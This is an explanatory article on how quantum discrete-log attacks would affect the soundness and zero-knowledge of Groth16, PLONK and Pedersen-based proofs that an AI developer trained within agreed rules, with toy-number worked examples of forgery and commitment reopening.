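# Soundness and zero-knowledge of succinct proofs about AI training under quantum attack

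## Succinct proofs about AI training and what a quantum computer would break

A succinct proof is a short piece of data showing that a long computation had a stated result. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, whoever checks it learns nothing about the secret inputs. Sefranek, in *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*, traces the idea to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s, and several projects, including the cryptocurrency Zcash, now use such proofs. Applied to AI, they would let a developer show that it trained a model within agreed rules while keeping the training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret.

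The most compact succinct proofs depend on the assumption that nobody can solve the discrete-logarithm problem on elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve it. The damage to proofs about training would depend on which of their properties rely on the problem being hard, and some rely on this more than others.

### A developer, an inspector and a banned dataset

Suppose a developer has agreed not to train on certain records, such as a list of papers on dangerous pathogens. An inspector, who may work for a regulator or a treaty partner, wants to know whether the developer kept to the agreement. The inspector could repeat the training run, but that would cost roughly as much as the original and require the developer to hand over its weights and dataset, which may be its most valuable secrets.

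So the developer publishes two commitments instead, one to its weights and one to its dataset. A commitment is a short public value that fixes secret data. A simple way to make one is to join the data to a random string and hash the result. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a fingerprint of fixed length (32 bytes for the common SHA-256). A good commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data.

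The developer, called the prover, then makes a proof about the committed data for the inspector, called the verifier. The public statement being proved is roughly that the weights behind the first commitment came from applying the declared training procedure to the dataset behind the second, and that no record in that dataset is on the banned list. The secret values that make the statement true are called the witness. They are the weights, the dataset, the random strings inside the two commitments and the intermediate results of training.

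Soundness means that a prover within the assumed limits has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. Zero-knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement.

In this example, the inspector needs knowledge soundness, a slightly stronger form of soundness which requires that whoever produces an accepted proof knows a valid witness. A commitment that hides its contents well could in principle open to a great many datasets, so the inspector learns almost nothing from the fact that some clean dataset fits the published value. The inspector needs to know that the developer actually has a clean dataset that fits. Binding then ensures that the developer cannot swap in another.

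Cryptographers distinguish a proof in the strict sense, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, from an argument, which holds only against provers whose power is within assumed limits. The succinct proofs discussed here are arguments, although nearly everyone calls them proofs.

### Three families of proof

Before proving starts, someone has to translate the training procedure into algebra. For the first two families, the result is an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime. The prover fills in every value in the circuit and then shows that the values satisfy all of these operations.

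Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, gives the shortest proofs. Each consists of three elements of an elliptic-curve group, about 128 bytes in total, regardless of the circuit's size. The verifier checks them with a pairing, a function of two curve points that can test a multiplication of undisclosed numbers. Groth16 requires a setup ceremony for every circuit. The participants use secret random numbers, together called the trapdoor, to produce public parameters called the reference string, and must then destroy the trapdoor. In the running example, changing the model's architecture or the number of training steps would generally change the circuit, so the developer and the inspector would need a new ceremony.

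PLONK, by Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, removes that inconvenience because one reference string serves any circuit up to a chosen size. Later participants can add fresh randomness to the string, and according to Sefranek, soundness then needs only one honest contributor so far. The prover encodes the circuit's values as polynomials and commits to each with the Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg (KZG) scheme, in which a commitment is a single group element. A full proof has nine group elements and six ordinary numbers, about 480 bytes. The KZG reference string contains curve points built from successive powers of one secret number, which is the trapdoor.

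STARKs use no elliptic curves. The prover writes the computation out as a table of values, encodes the table as polynomials of low degree, and commits to their values with a hash function. The verifier then inspects a few randomly chosen positions. STARKs need no ceremony, so they have no trapdoor. However, the proofs are much larger, and their length grows polylogarithmically with the computation, that is, in step with a power of its logarithm. If that power were two, a computation of a billion steps would need a proof a little over twice as long as one of a million steps. Sefranek notes that cryptographers currently consider STARKs secure against quantum computers, unlike systems that rely on discrete logarithms in elliptic-curve groups.

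### Discrete logarithms and Shor's algorithm

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + 7, here with all arithmetic done modulo a prime. A geometric rule makes it possible to add two points on the curve and get a third. Modulo 13 this curve has only seven elements: six points and a zero element. Start from the point G = (7, 5) and keep adding G. The multiples are

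- 2G = (8, 5)
- 3G = (11, 8)
- 4G = (11, 5)
- 5G = (8, 8)
- 6G = (7, 8)

and 7G is the zero element, after which the cycle begins again. The discrete-logarithm problem is to work backwards: given G and Q = (8, 8), find the multiplier. Here it is 5, as anyone can see from the list.

Real curves are too large for such a list. The curve secp256k1, which protects Bitcoin signatures, has the same equation, but its prime is 256 bits long and its group has about 2²⁵⁶ elements. Computing a multiple of G is still easy, because repeated doubling reaches any multiple in at most about five hundred additions. Finding which multiple a given point is takes far longer. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best generic attacks on an ordinary computer need a number of steps proportional to the square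 root of the field size. For a 256-bit curve that is about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a machine running a billion billion steps a second some ten trillion years.

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm avoids the search by exploiting a repeating pattern. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes one run. The computer puts two registers, a and b, into a superposition of many values and computes the point aG − bQ for all of them together. It then applies a quantum Fourier transform, which picks out periodic structure, and measures the registers.

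On the small curve above, Q is 5G, so aG − bQ equals (a − 5b)G. Raising a by 5 and b by 1 therefore leaves the point unchanged, and this regularity contains the secret. In the ideal case the measurement gives two numbers u and v for which 5u + v is a multiple of 7. The attacker does not know the 5. But if the run returns u = 3 and v = 6, the attacker looks for a multiplier d that makes 3d + 6 a multiple of 7, and among the numbers from 0 to 6 only d = 5 will do. (A run that returns two zeros reveals nothing, and the attacker repeats it.)

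Longer keys are a poor defence against Shor's algorithm, because its work grows only roughly with the cube of the key length, whereas the work of the classical attack doubles with every two bits added. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that moving from 256-bit to 1,024-bit curves would multiply the quantum attack's running time by about 64 and require almost five thousand logical qubits. They doubt that the longer curve would survive for long after the shorter one was broken.

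Hash functions have no comparable pattern to exploit. The general quantum attack on them uses Grover's search algorithm, which finds one item among N in about √N steps. It would reduce the work of finding an input that matches a given 256-bit fingerprint from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible. Babbush and colleagues point out that the overhead of error correction consumes nearly all of this speed-up, and that Grover's algorithm gains little from running on many machines at once. They show that even if a quantum computer could evaluate SHA-256 in one microsecond, which is unrealistically fast, it would search at less than a hundredth of the speed of a single popular Bitcoin-mining machine.

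### How large a machine the attack needs

The estimates depend mainly on the number of logical qubits, which indicates how big the computer must be, and the number of Toffoli gates, which indicates how long it must run without a mistake. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* describes logical qubits as error-corrected qubits, each made of hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates as resource-intensive elementary operations that largely determine the running time.

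In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues, a team led by Google, estimated that attacking secp256k1 would take fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. They calculated that fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits would suffice, nearly twenty times fewer than an earlier estimate. They kept their circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof about them instead. But by June, Schrottenloher (2026) had already published an open design, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, that uses about 1.5% more qubits and somewhat fewer gates.

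Later work has reduced the attack's requirements or worked out the attack for particular hardware. In July, Luo and colleagues reduced the number of logical qubits needed to 835. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) works out the attack for a trapped-ion machine planned by IonQ. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe and nine co-authors, 2026) does so for a type of superconducting qubit designed to suppress one of the two basic kinds of error, and assumes that this kind never occurs. In November, Guang and colleagues split the attack into many short runs, so the computer has to stay free of errors for less time at a stretch.

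| 2026 | Estimate | Qubits | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Babbush and colleagues | under 1,200 logical; under 500,000 physical | 90 million Toffoli gates; about 23 minutes |
| June | Schrottenloher | 1,192 logical | about 72 million Toffoli gates |
| July | Luo and colleagues | 835 logical | about 2 billion Toffoli gates |
| September | Häner and colleagues | about 1,450 logical; 19,397 physical | 40 million Toffoli gates; 25.7 days, with a 63% chance of success |
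| October | Londe | at most 30,000 physical | 1 hour |
| November | Guang and colleagues | 1,246 logical | 102 runs of 11.9 million Toffoli gates each |

Guang and colleagues argue that difficulty is better measured by the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates in a run than by the number of logical qubits alone, since every qubit can fail at every step and one logical error can spoil the result. By that measure, the July design is about fifteen times more demanding than the Google-led one, even though its 835 logical qubits are the fewest in the table. The physical-qubit counts are also hard to compare, because they assume different hardware, some of it much further from demonstration than the rest.

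All six estimates are for secp256k1, which does not support pairings, so Groth16 and PLONK with KZG have to use other curves. Babbush and colleagues made no rigorous estimate for those curves. They expect that breaking alt_bn128, a common 256-bit pairing curve, would take only moderately more resources. They also expect the first machines capable of breaking secp256k1 to be able to break BLS12-381, even though its coordinates take 381 bits and some of the quantum registers would grow by half.

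The speed of a quantum attack matters less for a reference string than for a Bitcoin payment. A thief has only minutes to intercept a payment before the network records it. A reference string can stay public and unchanged for years, so an attack that takes 26 days is almost as useful as one that takes 23 minutes.

No quantum computer able to run the attack is publicly known, and IonQ's announcement of the September estimate, *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint* (2026), states that none exists today. PostQuantum's *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* cites an experiment by the company QuEra with up to 96 logical qubits on a machine of 448 atoms. The qubit count alone understates the remaining gap, because the attack also needs error rates low enough to survive tens of millions of operations, and those 96 qubits had only light error correction. However, Babbush and colleagues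 think it conceivable that thefts on a blockchain, rather than an announcement, will reveal the first capable machine, so the lack of an announcement is only moderate evidence that nobody has one.

Nobody knows when a quantum computer might be able to solve the discrete-logarithm problem. The developer and the inspector can hardly plan around an unknown date, but they can work out in advance which of their proof's two guarantees would fail and which of them would lose protection. Soundness protects the inspector against a developer who cheats, and zero-knowledge protects the developer against an inspector, or anyone else, who wants its weights and data.

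## Soundness: how a discrete-log attacker forges proofs

A cheating developer wants the inspector to accept a false statement, for instance that a dataset contains no banned records when it contains several. A proof system is sound if the developer's chance of succeeding is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the security parameter, which sets the size of the groups and hashes.

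Knowledge soundness needs a second algorithm, the extractor. In Sefranek's definition, the prover sees the reference string, then chooses a statement and produces a proof. The extractor receives the same reference string and the prover's random choices, and outputs a candidate witness. The system is knowledge-sound if every efficient prover has an efficient extractor for which there is only a negligible chance that the verifier accepts the proof and the extractor's witness is invalid. To "know" a witness therefore means that an efficient algorithm could compute it from what the prover has.

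Soundness and knowledge soundness differ for statements that are always true. On the seven-element curve from the previous section, every point Q is a multiple of G, so the statement "some multiplier takes G to Q" is true for every Q, and a verifier that accepted an empty proof of it would be perfectly sound. On a full-sized curve, such a verifier would not be knowledge-sound, because a prover could send the empty proof without knowing the multiplier. Knowledge soundness implies ordinary soundness, because a false statement has no valid witness for an extractor to find. An attacker who can prove false statements has therefore broken both.

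Both definitions cover only efficient provers, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some power of the security parameter. A prover who can run Shor's algorithm exceeds the limits that Groth16 and PLONK assume.

### Why a short proof cannot be sound against everyone

Soundness against provers of unlimited power would be better, but succinct proofs of general statements almost certainly cannot have it. These statements are in NP, which means that anyone holding the witness can check them reasonably quickly. Suppose that proofs are b bits long and that a statement has a proof the verifier accepts exactly when it is true. Then anyone could find out whether a statement is true by trying all 2ᵇ possible proofs. If b stayed small as the statements grew, this would be a fast method for solving every problem in NP, including thousands for which decades of research have found none.

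*On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997) shows that a very short conversation between prover and verifier can settle only fairly easy problems, even if the verifier can toss coins, ask questions and make occasional mistakes, as in real proof systems. The proof represents every possible conversation as a tree. If the two exchange at most c bits, the tree has at most about 2ᶜ⁺¹ branching points. Working backwards from the ends, one can calculate how well the best possible cheater would do by taking an average wherever the verifier tosses coins and the best branch wherever the prover chooses. A random sample of the verifier's coin tosses gives a good enough estimate. The whole calculation takes time exponential in c but only polynomial in the size of the statement, so it is fast when the conversation is very short.

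Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, counted only the bits that the prover sends. This measure is more useful for Groth16 and PLONK, because we can treat their long reference string as a message from the verifier. They found that if a prover could establish the hardest NP statements by sending a number of bits logarithmic in the statement's size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. That hierarchy is a series of increasingly hard problem classes, which complexity theorists generally expect to be distinct. Polylogarithmic-length proofs would have a similar but somewhat weaker consequence.

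These results are conditional, since nobody has proved that the unlikely consequences are false. But a more direct argument applies to succinct proofs that are also perfectly zero-knowledge. Fuchsbauer points out in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* that perfect zero-knowledge means every reference string has a trapdoor, and anyone who knows the trapdoor can prove false statements. A prover with unlimited computing power could compute the trapdoor.

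Short arguments avoid all of this because they only have to resist provers of limited computing power. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that every NP statement has an argument of polylogarithmic length if collisions in a suitable hash function are hard enough to find. So accepting proofs of false statements exist in succinct systems, usually in enormous numbers, and only the difficulty of finding one protects the inspector.

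### Forging a Groth16 proof

A pairing-friendly curve has two groups of points, with base points G₁ and G₂. The pairing maps aG₁ and bG₂ to a value that depends only on the product ab.

A Groth16 ceremony chooses five secret numbers, α, β, γ, δ and τ. The reference string contains multiples of the base points such as αG₁, βG₂ and δG₂, along with many combinations that depend on the circuit. Fuchsbauer gives the whole scheme. A proof consists of three points, and if A, B and C are the multipliers behind them, the verifier accepts when

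A·B = αβ + P + C·δ

with all arithmetic modulo the size of the group. P is the part that depends on the public inputs, which in the running example would be the developer's two commitments and a fingerprint of the banned list. The verifier never sees any of these numbers. It pairs the corresponding points and checks that the two sides match.

An honest prover doesn't know δ, so it cannot solve this equation for C by division. Instead it adds up points that the ceremony has already divided by δ, in proportions given by its witness. The reference string contains such points only in combinations that fit the circuit, so if the witness breaks any of the circuit's constraints, the points don't add up to the required C.

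A discrete-log attacker has a much easier time:

1. Take the published points αG₁, βG₁, δG₁ and τG₁ and compute their discrete logarithms, which are α, β, δ and τ.
2. Choose the statement to be "proved", true or false, and compute P from its public inputs.
3. Choose any numbers A and B.
4. Solve for C = (A·B − αβ − P)/δ.
5. Publish the points AG₁, BG₂ and CG₁ as the proof.

Suppose the attacker is working in a toy group of 101 elements, so all arithmetic is modulo 101, and has recovered α = 3, β = 5 and δ = 7. The public inputs of the false statement give P = 20. The attacker picks A = 10 and B = 12, so A·B = 120 ≡ 19. Subtracting αβ = 15 and P = 20 gives −16 ≡ 85. Dividing by δ = 7 is the same as multiplying by 29, since 7 × 29 = 203 ≡ 1, so C = 85 × 29 = 2,465 ≡ 41.

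The verifier's check now succeeds because the right-hand side is 15 + 20 + 41 × 7 = 322, which reduces to 19, the same as the left-hand side.

The attacker used no weights, dataset or other witness, and does not need to know whether the statement is true. If the banned list or one of the commitments changed so that P became 21, the same A and B would work with C = 12.

For any statement and any choice of A and B, exactly one C satisfies the equation. In a group of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, every statement, true or false, therefore has roughly 2⁵⁰⁸ accepting proofs. They are still hard to find by chance, because a random triple of points passes the check only about once in 2²⁵⁴ attempts.

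An attacker can forge a proof with one discrete logarithm instead of four. Fuchsbauer, while studying a different question, showed how to make witness-free proofs from two, τ and δ. To use only one, the attacker copies αG₁ and βG₂ from the reference string as the first two points of the proof. A·B then cancels αβ in the verification equation, which leaves C = −P/δ. The verifier obtains P by pairing γG₂ with a point that anyone can compute from the public inputs, so the attacker can multiply that same point by −γ/δ to get the third point of the proof. The ratio γ/δ is a single discrete logarithm, that of γG₂ to the base δG₂. Computing it would take more work than computing a logarithm in the first group, because points of the second group have larger coordinates. In the toy example, the forgery is A = 3, B = 5 and C = 26. The one-logarithm attack agrees with the analysis by Zcash's developers,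 who, according to PostQuantum, found that one logarithm on the curve BLS12-381 is enough to attack the cryptocurrency's two oldest private pools.

A forger who always used the same A and B would be easy to spot, but the forgeries are easy to disguise. *Groth16 SNARKs are Randomizable and (Weakly) Simulation Extractable* (Kohlweiss and Volkhov, 2020) notes that anyone can turn a valid Groth16 proof into a fresh, random-looking proof of the same statement.

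All of this is consistent with the existing security proofs for Groth16. Kohlweiss and Volkhov describe it as knowledge-sound in the generic and algebraic group models, idealised settings that restrict how an attacker can handle curve points. In the generic model, for example, the attacker can only combine and compare points, one operation at a time, and cannot exploit how a computer represents them. Shor's algorithm combines points in superposition, which the model does not allow.

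### Forging a PLONK proof

PLONK's reference string is built from a single secret number, τ. In Sefranek's specification, the string for a circuit of n gates contains G₁, τG₁ and so on up to τⁿ⁺²G₁, along with G₂ and τG₂. The attacker can recover τ by computing the discrete logarithm of τG₁ alone, so the higher powers add no protection.

To see what τ is good for, take one KZG commitment. The prover commits to a polynomial f by publishing the point cG₁, where c = f(τ). It can compute this point from the powers in the reference string without knowing τ. Later the verifier names a number z and asks for the value of f there. The prover answers with a value y and an opening proof, which is another point πG₁, and the verifier uses a pairing to check that

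c − y = π·(τ − z).

This works because f(X) − y is divisible by X − z exactly when f(z) = y. If the claimed value is right, the quotient is a polynomial and the prover can build πG₁ from the published powers. If it is wrong, the division leaves a remainder, and the prover has no way to produce the point. An attacker who knows τ doesn't need a polynomial at all, because c, y, τ and z are just numbers and

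π = (c − y)/(τ − z).

Again modulo 101, let τ = 9 and suppose the developer has committed to f(X) = 5X + 5, so c = f(9) = 50. At z = 4 the true value is 25, and the honest opening proof is π = (50 − 25)/(9 − 4) = 5. To claim 77 instead, the attacker computes π = (50 − 77)/(9 − 4). The numerator is −27 ≡ 74, and dividing by 5 gives π = 35. The verifier accepts this proof because 35 × 5 = 175 ≡ 74 (mod 101).

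The same commitment now has two accepted values at the same point, which breaks evaluation binding. *On Knowledge-Soundness of Plonk in ROM from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Lipmaa, Parisella and Siim, 2024) uses this term for the requirement that finding two such values be infeasible. Anyone who found them without knowing τ could subtract one check from the other and obtain the point 1/(τ − z)·G₁. The d-Strong Diffie–Hellman assumption rules this out, and PostQuantum names it as the basis of KZG's binding. The assumption fails against a discrete-log attacker, who can compute τ.

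A full PLONK proof contains seven commitments, six claimed values and two opening proofs. The prover computes a series of random challenges along the way, each by hashing everything it has produced so far, but this does not stop the forger. The forger can pick the seven commitments at random, hash them to get the evaluation point z, and then pick the six values at random too. From these and the public inputs, the verifier will compute two combined points, D₁ and D₂, and test one opening at z and one at zω, where ω is a public constant of the circuit. The forger computes D₁ and D₂ in the same way, multiplies D₁ by 1/(τ − z) and D₂ by 1/(τ − zω), and submits the results as the two opening proofs. Both checks hold, so their combination also holds for any random weight the verifier uses.

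The attack affects many systems besides PLONK. According to Lipmaa and colleagues, almost all known zero-knowledge systems whose proof length does not depend on the size of the witness use KZG, either openly or in disguised form. Their work strengthened the case for PLONK's security by replacing idealised models of the curve with assumptions whose failure could in principle be demonstrated. An attacker who knows τ breaks those assumptions too.

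### What one recovered trapdoor buys

Stealing bitcoins with a quantum computer takes a separate discrete logarithm for each key, but an attacker who recovers the trapdoor of a reference string can reuse it to forge any proof under that string. In Groth16 the trapdoor covers every statement about one circuit, while in PLONK it covers every circuit that fits the string, including those of unrelated projects that share it.

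The trapdoor is only about 32 bytes long, so it is easy to copy or sell. Once someone has computed it, anyone who has it can forge proofs on an ordinary laptop. A developer without a quantum computer could therefore cheat its inspector by getting the trapdoor from someone who had used one to compute it.

Setup ceremonies were meant to prevent anyone from holding the trapdoor. Fuchsbauer describes the one Zcash ran, in which the participants could break soundness only if all of them colluded. This protects strongly against dishonest participants but not at all against a discrete-log attacker, who can compute the combined secret from the public string even after every participant has deleted their share. Adding fresh randomness to a PLONK string changes τ, so the attacker has to repeat the computation. This helps only if inspectors stop accepting the old string and the attack remains slow.

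A forgery might also go unnoticed for a long time. Zcash is a recent example, although the cause there was a programming error. In May 2026 a researcher found that the circuit for Orchard, one of Zcash's private pools, was missing a constraint. The flaw could have let someone create counterfeit coins, and the pool's privacy would have hidden it. PostQuantum reports that the flaw had been live since 2022, and that nobody can tell from the public record whether anyone had used it.

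Google's zero-knowledge proof about its secret attack circuits certified the execution of a program that contained errors. The security firm Trail of Bits used those errors to forge a proof that it had better circuits than Google's. Google fixed this by patching the program, which was enough because the underlying proof systems, including Groth16, had worked correctly. If discrete logarithms became easy, Groth16 itself would accept false statements, and patching the program would not help.

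### Proof systems without a trapdoor

The succinct proof systems Halo 2 and Bulletproofs rely on elliptic curves but need no secret setup, so an attacker has no trapdoor to recover. An attacker who can compute discrete logs can still forge proofs, because the commitments these systems use are then no longer binding.

The basic tool is the Pedersen commitment, which uses two public points G and H whose relation nobody knows, typically because the designers derived them by hashing a public phrase. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random number r and publishes mG + rH. It opens the commitment by revealing m and r. To open the same commitment to a different number, the developer would have to change r to compensate exactly, which requires knowing the discrete logarithm of H to the base G.

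Suppose the attacker has found that H = 6G (h = g⁶ in multiplicative notation). Working modulo 101, a commitment to 40 with randomness 10 is the point (40 + 6 × 10)G = 100G. A commitment to 70 with randomness 5 is the same point, since (70 + 6 × 5)G = 100G. The developer can therefore open the commitment as either value, and the verifier will accept both. The developer can also open it as any other value, such as 41 with randomness 94.

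In Bulletproofs and Halo 2, the prover commits to a long list of numbers and then answers random challenges about them. Soundness requires the prover to fix these numbers before it learns the challenges. A prover that can open its commitments to different numbers can wait for the challenges and then choose numbers that satisfy them. According to PostQuantum, Halo 2 would be hard to repair because its verification relies on the algebra of these commitments. PLONK is easier to repair because its commitment scheme is separate from the rest of the system, so engineers can replace KZG with a hash-based scheme.

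A longer list of numbers is no harder to falsify. A vector Pedersen commitment gives each number its own base point and adds a single random term rH. To swap all the committed numbers, the developer can combine the differences into a single curve point and compute its discrete logarithm to the base H, which gives the correction to r. One run of Shor's algorithm would be enough to replace a model's entire list of weights, even if it had a trillion entries.

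### Old commitments reopened as different data

For proofs about training, this second kind of failure can outlast the first. Suppose a developer published a Pedersen commitment in 2026 to a dataset that contained banned records. Years later the inspector, worried about quantum computers, demands a new proof from a system that is secure against them. The developer uses a discrete-log attack to open the old commitment to a different dataset, one without the banned records. It then trains a model on that dataset and uses the same attack to open its old weight commitment to the new model's weights.

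The developer can now prove that it knows an opening of the published commitments that satisfies every rule. The new proof system is working correctly, because the statement is true and the developer knows a valid witness, but that witness is unrelated to the model that the developer trained and deployed in 2026. Improving the proof system alone cannot help, because the commitments no longer bind the developer to the original data.

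Zcash's developers faced the same problem. Zcash represents private funds as notes, each of which records an amount, an owner and other data. The public ledger shows only a commitment to each note. *Orchard Quantum Recoverability* (ZIP 2005; Hopwood and Grigg, 2025) describes an attack that would still work even if Zcash switched to a proof system that quantum computers could not break and rebuilt the public tree of commitments with a safe hash function. An attacker who could compute discrete logarithms could find two different notes with the same commitment, put the less valuable note into the system, and later spend the more valuable one, creating money out of nothing.

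Their remedy keeps the commitment formula but changes how the wallet derives the random number. Previously, the wallet derived it from a secret seed and one other field of the note. Under the new rule, it hashes the seed together with the note's full contents, including the amount and the recipient.

The toy commitment shows why this helps. Suppose the random number r must equal a hash of the committed value m. The attacker still knows that H = 6G and can work out that 70 needs randomness 5. But 70 is now a valid opening only if its hash happens to be 5, which the attacker cannot arrange. It can only try one value after another, looking for a match.

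In the real system, a match is very unlikely. The tree holds at most 2³² notes, and Hopwood and Grigg calculate that each attempt to invent a note that matches one of them succeeds with probability at most about 2³³ in 2²⁵⁴, or one in 2²²¹. They treat the hash function as a source of random numbers, a standard assumption that known quantum attacks do not threaten.

The hash rule protects a commitment only if someone later checks that it was followed. Zcash's current proofs don't check this, and Zcash's *Quantum Recoverability* says that spending the new notes today is no safer against a quantum attacker than before. If Zcash ever has to shut down its current protocol, a future one could require owners to prove that they derived their random numbers correctly, but nobody has finished designing it.

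The rule also has to be in place when a wallet creates the note, so owners of older notes have to move their money into new ones while the old system is still secure. Hopwood and Grigg warn that money left in the older Sapling pool would become inaccessible after a shutdown. The new notes arrived with an upgrade on July 28, 2026, which also closed the Orchard pool to new deposits. PostQuantum reports that Orchard held about 3.66 million coins at that time, and that by mid-August a little over 1.5 million coins, not all of them from Orchard, had entered the new pool.

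An AI developer starting today can avoid the problem more simply by committing to its weights and data with an ordinary hash function, as in the running example. A developer that has already published curve-based commitments would need to do something like what Zcash's users are doing, such as publishing new hash-based commitments to the same data and proving that they match the old ones. The inspector could rely on that proof only if the developer made it before discrete logarithms became easy to compute, because afterwards the developer could commit to any data and prove that the new commitment matches the old one.

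## Zero-knowledge: why more computing power does not reveal the secret

An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms cannot extract the weights or training data from a Groth16 or PLONK proof that the developer made honestly and correctly, even with unlimited computing power.

### Proofs made without the secret

The usual definition of zero-knowledge makes "reveals nothing" precise with a simulator, an efficient algorithm that produces proofs without the witness. In Sefranek's version, which covers systems with a reference string, the simulator creates the string and therefore has its trapdoor. The attacker sees the string and chooses a true statement and a witness for it. It then receives either a real proof, made with that witness, or a simulated one, made from only the statement and the trapdoor. The system is zero-knowledge if the attacker can hardly tell which it received.

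Suppose a program could extract the developer's weights from a proof. It would have to work about as often on a simulated proof of the same statement, because otherwise its success rate would distinguish the two. The simulated proof is made without the weights, so the program could have found anything it finds from the public statement and the trapdoor, without the developer's proof.

Since the attacker chooses the witness, the definition also ensures that an inspector who suspects the developer trained on a particular dataset cannot even use the proof to confirm the guess. But the definition covers only the proof. The statement includes the developer's two commitments, and zero-knowledge does not stop a commitment from revealing its contents.

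The guarantee comes in three grades:

- Perfect zero-knowledge means that real and simulated proofs have exactly the same distribution. An attacker of any power, shown one or the other at random, guesses right half the time.
- Statistical zero-knowledge allows a negligible difference ε between the distributions. An attacker of unlimited power then guesses right with probability at most (1 + ε)/2.
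- Computational zero-knowledge allows the distributions to be completely different, as long as no efficient attacker can notice. A better algorithm or a new kind of computer can end this guarantee, and Shor's algorithm would end it for any system that hides its witness behind a discrete logarithm.

### Groth16: the same proofs from every witness

A Groth16 proof consists of three points whose multipliers satisfy A·B = αβ + P + C·δ. Groth, in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, has the honest prover start from two numbers that depend on the witness. Call them U and V. The prover then draws two fresh random numbers, r and s, and sets

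A = U + rδ and B = V + sδ.

(As before, it works only with points from the reference string and never learns δ.)

Because δ is not zero, rδ takes every value modulo the group size exactly once as r runs through all its possible values. A is therefore uniformly random whatever the value of U, and B is uniformly random for the same reason. Given A and B, the verifier's equation allows only one value for C. The honest prover computes this value by adding the correction sA + rB − rsδ to a part that depends on the witness.

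Take the toy group of 101 elements again, with α = 3, β = 5, δ = 7 and P = 20. This time the statement is true. A discrete-log attacker unmasks the three points of the developer's proof and finds A = 10, B = 12 and C = 41. Suppose that two different witnesses would satisfy the statement:

| | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| U | 30 | 55 |
| r | 26 | 8 |
| A = U + 7r | 212 ≡ 10 | 111 ≡ 10 |
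| V | 40 | 33 |
| s | 97 | 98 |
| B = V + 7s | 719 ≡ 12 | 719 ≡ 12 |
| Part of C from the witness | 51 | 9 |
| Correction sA + rB − rsδ | 91 | 32 |
| C | 142 ≡ 41 | 41 |

Both witnesses explain the proof perfectly. Each does so with exactly one choice of r and s, and the prover was as likely to draw 26 and 97 as 8 and 98. The attacker in this example knows the whole trapdoor, which doesn't help, because the numbers it lacks are r and s. The developer drew them for this one proof and never published them. (If it reused them, left them out or let them leak, the argument would no longer hold.)

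In a full-sized group, every statement has about 2⁵⁰⁸ accepting proofs, as calculated in the previous section. An honest prover in effect picks one of them uniformly at random, whatever its witness.

Groth's definition of perfect zero-knowledge gives the attacker the trapdoor along with the proof, and still requires the attacker's behaviour to be exactly the same for real and simulated proofs. So an attacker who recovers the trapdoor with a quantum computer learns nothing that the security proof assumed to be secret.

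### The simulator is also the forger

Groth simulates a Groth16 proof by picking A and B at random and using the trapdoor to solve the verifier's equation for C. The attacker in the previous section forged proofs the same way. Its forgery for a false statement with P = 20 had the same three numbers, 10, 12 and 41, as the honest proof in the table.

The algorithm that shows why honest proofs reveal nothing is therefore the same algorithm that proves false statements.

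A non-interactive system could not avoid this by omitting the setup. Groth (2017) outlines the reason, which goes back to Goldreich and Oren. In a system with no reference string, the simulator would need only the statement, so anyone could run it and check its output with the ordinary verifier. The verifier would accept if the statement were true, because simulated proofs resemble real ones, and reject if it were false, because the system is sound. Together, the two programs would quickly decide whether any statement was true, so the system could handle only statements that the inspector could check without help.

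*NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro, 2016) proves a related result for systems that do use a common reference string. A system that is zero-knowledge when the string is generated honestly cannot also be sound when a cheating prover generates it, again except for statements that verifiers could check themselves. The cheating prover runs the simulator's setup, keeps the trapdoor, and publishes a string that nobody can efficiently tell from an honestly generated one.

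### PLONK: blinding with the vanishing polynomial

PLONK proofs need more careful hiding because they reveal some values of the prover's polynomials. Each of the circuit's n gates has its own point, a power of the public constant ω. A witness polynomial, such as the one for the gates' left inputs, equals the correct wire value at each gate's point. If the prover committed to this polynomial unmodified, a discrete-log attacker could test any suspected dataset by checking whether it gives the same commitment and revealed value.

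The prover therefore adds a random multiple of the vanishing polynomial, Z(X) = Xⁿ − 1, which is zero at every gate's point and nowhere else. Instead of f(X), it commits to

f(X) + (ρ₁X + ρ₂)·Z(X),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are fresh random numbers. The values at the gates stay the same, so the circuit's checks still work, while the values everywhere else shift by random amounts.

The prover needs two random coefficients here because a discrete-log attacker can learn the polynomial's value at two points. The proof includes the value at the challenge point z, and the attacker can obtain the value at τ by computing the discrete logarithm of the commitment. Sefranek proves more generally that k random coefficients make the values at any k points uniform and independent, provided that none of the points belongs to a gate. The polynomial that checks the wiring between gates gets three random coefficients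 because a later commitment also depends on its value at τω.

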